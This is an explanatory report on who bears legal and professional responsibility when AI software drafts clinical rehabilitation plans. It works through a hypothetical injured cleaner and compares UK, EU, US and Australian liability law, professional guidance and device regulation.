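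#### The developer

The trust may be able to recover the money it pays from the developer, depending on their contract. The cleaner has no contract with the developer, so he would have to show that it owed him a duty and was careless. Emails showing that the developer knew its tool often missed nerve damage in patients with diabetes would greatly help his case. He would find it harder to claim against a company that supplied only the underlying language model, since that company may not have known how the tool would use the model.

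English law allows people injured by a defective product to claim without proving carelessness. But the taskforce thinks this strict liability covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so it could apply to faulty AI in a powered knee brace but probably not to the same AI on a website.

The taskforce's view is that supplying software updates could also support a duty of care for the developer. Mondaq's *AI Liability* describes this view as surprising. The article recommends keeping good records, because disputes over AI will often depend on evidence of what caused the harm. The trust would need to know which version of the software wrote the cleaner's plan, what information it received and what the physiotherapist changed.

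#### The employer

The cleaning company must take reasonable care of its workers' safety, which includes assessing the risks of mopping stairs at night. It could reasonably give some weight to a plan that an NHS physiotherapist had approved. But if the cleaner had told his supervisor that he couldn't feel his feet, the company should have kept him off the stairs and asked for a new assessment. The supervisor could then have seen that the job was dangerous without knowing that AI had written the plan.

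If the trust and the company both contributed to the same injury, the cleaner could usually claim the full amount from either. The court could then divide the cost between them.

### A different claim in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the cleaner lived in Germany, he might be able to claim against the developer without proving it was careless. He would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

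The directive also makes those things easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely.

Claims over complex cases could still be difficult to win. A developer could argue that its software worked properly and that the referral was at fault for omitting the patient's numb feet. The patient could reply that a safe product would have included a question about numbness. The courts have not yet decided how much information a planning tool should request beyond what is in the referral.

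### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

In Australia, the starting point is *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, from the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra). Ahpra works with the boards that register physiotherapists, occupational therapists and doctors, including those who practise occupational medicine. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Use of artificial intelligence in physiotherapy* (2026) supplements Ahpra's guidance, which takes precedence if the two conflict. In the UK, the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (CSP) has published 46 principles.

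| Topic | Ahpra | APA | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Apply human judgement to all output, and test tools before clinical use | A registered physiotherapist must oversee the AI and remains responsible for the care | Physiotherapists remain accountable, with a clear route to human review |
| Consent | Obtain it when a tool needs the patient's personal data | Obtain it when AI assists in the patient's care | Obtain it before using AI in the patient's care, and let patients decline where possible |
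| Disclosure | Tell patients about AI use, in as much detail as the use requires | Tell patients, and do not present AI content as entirely your own | Make clear when AI is in use and how it may influence decisions |
| Records | Check AI-written records, and ideally note the patient's response to the request for consent | Document consent | No principle on recording AI use |
| Competence | Know the tool's intended use, limitations, training and testing | Keep learning, and use a tool only for its validated purpose | Use only tools that match your own scope of practice |

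The APA's rule on validated purposes could be the strictest in the table. Read literally, it would stop physiotherapists from using a general chatbot to plan rehabilitation after complicated surgery, because nobody has validated one for that purpose. Disclosure would also require a change in habits if US practice is any guide, since few of the AI users in Clancy's survey always disclosed their use.

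HCPC is still gathering information to help shape future regulation of AI use. According to its *Share your insights on your use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the survey closed on 18 September 2026, and focus groups and interviews will follow. In February, HCPC (2026) and four other regulators published a joint statement covering education and training. Until HCPC publishes more specific guidance, its registrants must apply its general standards on matters such as consent, record-keeping and working within their competence.

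Some smaller regulators have moved faster. The General Osteopathic Council's *Interim guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in osteopathic practice* already covers accountability, AI literacy, consent and patient safety. In *AI in Physiotherapy Practice*, the Physiotherapy Board of New Zealand asks physiotherapists to consider whether a tool's training data reflect the diversity of their patients and whether the tool suits the local context. The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario notes in *Artificial intelligence principles for PTs* that AI inside a larger computer system may not be obvious, but the physiotherapist remains accountable. Physiotherapists cannot disclose AI use they don't know about, so the service needs to tell its staff which products contain AI.

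Guidance specific to occupational medicine is harder to find, although AI already drafts some of the field's documents. In *F-AI-KE news*, an editorial in an occupational health journal, Ballard (2025) reports that at least one commercial provider generates reports for managers from clinical notes within seconds. He urges practitioners to learn from a High Court case in which lawyers submitted fake legal authorities written by AI. A made-up court case is fairly easy to check, but a made-up work restriction is harder to spot because it looks much like any other. In Al Ghouch's study, for example, ChatGPT-4 added a restriction on night work that the doctor never recommended.

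#### Little help with complex cases

CSP comes closest to addressing complex cases. It calls for human review "especially where decisions are complex, contested, or affect safety". But it does not define a complex case, specify whether the reviewer should examine the patient, or set a minimum time for a review. APA states that its document is not guidance on how and when to use AI in practice.

The cleaner's physiotherapist could have obtained his consent, told him about the AI, read the draft and recorded all of this, and still sent him back to the stairs, because none of these steps would have revealed that his feet were numb. A more useful rule for such cases might require the physiotherapist to list the facts that could make the plan unsafe and confirm that someone has checked each one. If she could not, she would have to assess him before approving the plan.

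The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) is organised more practically, around what clinicians should do before, during and after using a tool, and includes clinical scenarios. Professional bodies could use the same format for a few complex rehabilitation cases, including one in which the right decision is to stop using the AI's draft.

### When planning software is a medical device

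Professional guidance governs the clinician, while medical device law governs the product. In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued by the Food and Drug Administration on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals falls outside device regulation. The guidance itself is not binding, but it interprets a law that sets four conditions. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

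1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

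For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended patients and the information the software needs. They should also explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. The output should alert the professional to missing information about the patient. A planning tool that followed this advice might have warned the cleaner's physiotherapist that it had no results from a test of sensation in his feet.

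A small change in a product's function can make it a device. One of the guidance's examples is software that uses the history and clinical findings of people with chronic low back pain to assign them to a single care pathway. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software if a professional reviews the recommendation, but it would if the software covered acute back pain after an accident, because the patient might need immediate treatment. An exercise app that analyses a patient's movements through a camera would probably fail the first condition, even if a physiotherapist carefully checked the results.

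The rules also depend on who receives the advice. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device, although FDA does not enforce the requirements for every low-risk product. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) criticises the lack of detail on patient-facing tools and notes that FDA still has not defined which decisions are "time-critical".

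A more basic weakness of the independent-review test is that software can pass it by making a proper review possible, even if the clinician does not carry one out. FDA recognises automation bias and reasons that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. But a physiotherapist reviewing 20 routine drafts an hour has no more time than many emergency doctors. The guidance considers how urgent the patient's condition is, so it could exempt software that a service then uses in a way that makes independent review impossible.

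Device law usually depends on what the developer intends a product to do, so general-purpose chatbots may fall outside it. Ahpra notes that generative AI tools, such as those that write consultation notes, usually have a general purpose and are not regulated as medical devices in Australia. A clinician who asks a chatbot for a treatment plan may therefore be using a product that no device regulator has assessed for that task. Even when the regulator has approved a tool, Ahpra expects practitioners to apply their own judgement.

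#### The UK in 2026

The UK has no direct equivalent of the American exemption. Software that a developer intends to treat patients or guide their treatment is generally a medical device, even if a clinician makes the final decision. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has confirmed that some voice tools are not devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A tool that drafts a letter about an exercise programme may therefore fall outside device rules that would apply to a tool that chooses the exercises.

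Developers can register products as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, on their own declaration and without an independent check. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, found that many AI products take this route and that some may need more oversight before anyone uses them.

The commission published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. It wants regulators to monitor AI products throughout their use, and the MHRA to be able to fine manufacturers that break the law. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes other recommendations, including that contracts clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, and that providers train their staff.

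On 6 October, the government agreed to take forward all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says the agreement did not immediately change the law.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject its advice and stop it safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

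The EU AI Act can classify health software as high-risk in two main ways. First, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs such an assessment, so many tools that draft rehabilitation plans should count as high-risk. Second, the Act lists particular uses as high-risk, including emergency triage and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services. The list also includes some employment uses, such as allocating tasks according to a worker's personal characteristics. If a developer does not intend a chatbot for medical use, the high-risk duties would generally not apply, even if patients ask it for exercises.

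The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals buying planning software in 2026 therefore cannot assume that it meets Article 14.

Being aware of automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it. The doctors in Qazi's trial had trained in evaluating AI output but still scored lower when some of the advice was wrong. The requirement that overseers have "support" could help more if regulators and courts interpret it to include enough time to check the advice.

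### Should the clinician who signs have to answer?

There are good reasons to hold the clinician responsible. She can examine the patient, and she is often the last person who could stop a bad plan. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to read its draft carefully. The patient also has a named person who must explain what happened, and going to her may be easier than finding out which of several companies supplied a faulty component.

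Critics argue that a signature does not give a clinician the time or information to find an error. Partly for this reason, Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability to the organisations that build and use AI. The National Commission thinks that clearer contracts could keep frontline staff from carrying "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a response from the technology trade association techUK, reports that unclear liability creates fear among both the companies that build AI and the services that use it.

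Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that 761 people and organisations responded to the commission's call for evidence, and that between 77% and 88% of each group considered the current legal framework insufficient or thought it had significant gaps. Respondents chose to take part, so they may have been more dissatisfied than most clinicians or patients.

The Jurisdiction Taskforce is more optimistic and says judges can adapt existing law to AI. Both views could be right. A court may be able to decide whether the cleaner's physiotherapist was negligent, but its decision might come years after she approved the plan. That would do little to help a colleague who has to decide now whether three minutes is enough.

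Much of the dispute depends on what the clinician could reasonably have discovered. If the physiotherapist had a free appointment and chose not to use it, holding her responsible seems fair. If the trust had no appointments and expected her to approve 20 plans an hour, the trust should bear most of the blame. English negligence law can make the trust pay damages in either case, but she could be the only one to face a professional investigation. She should therefore be able to refuse approval when she cannot check an important fact, and the trust should record how often this happens.

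#### How jurors judge clinicians

Judges usually decide clinical negligence claims in England, whereas juries often decide them in the United States. In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When AI had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not give the doctor similar protection.

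Bernstein and colleagues published a similar experiment about radiologists in 2025. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when AI had detected the bleed, compared with 56% when no AI was used and 50% when AI had also missed it. The results were similar in a scenario about lung cancer.

Participants in both experiments read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the evidence. The results still suggest that clinicians have a legal reason to follow AI advice, even when they doubt it. This could be particularly harmful in complex cases, where the right plan often departs from standard care. A note such as "no feeling in soles of feet, so no stairs" may not change a juror's mind, but it would show that the physiotherapist had a specific reason for her decision.

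### Licensing AI to act without approval

Another approach is to let AI make some decisions alone and hold the company that runs it responsible. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew more on its own. The company arranged malpractice insurance for the AI.

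Even after 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. Monitoring would therefore have to continue, and patients would need an easy way to report problems.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill does not cover rehabilitation plans.

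Renewing a prescription is a comparatively narrow task because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The cleaner's return to work required a new decision that depended partly on the feeling in his feet and the stairs at his workplace, and the software had no information about either. A licence could settle which company must compensate him after a fall, but someone would still have to test his feet before he went back to work.
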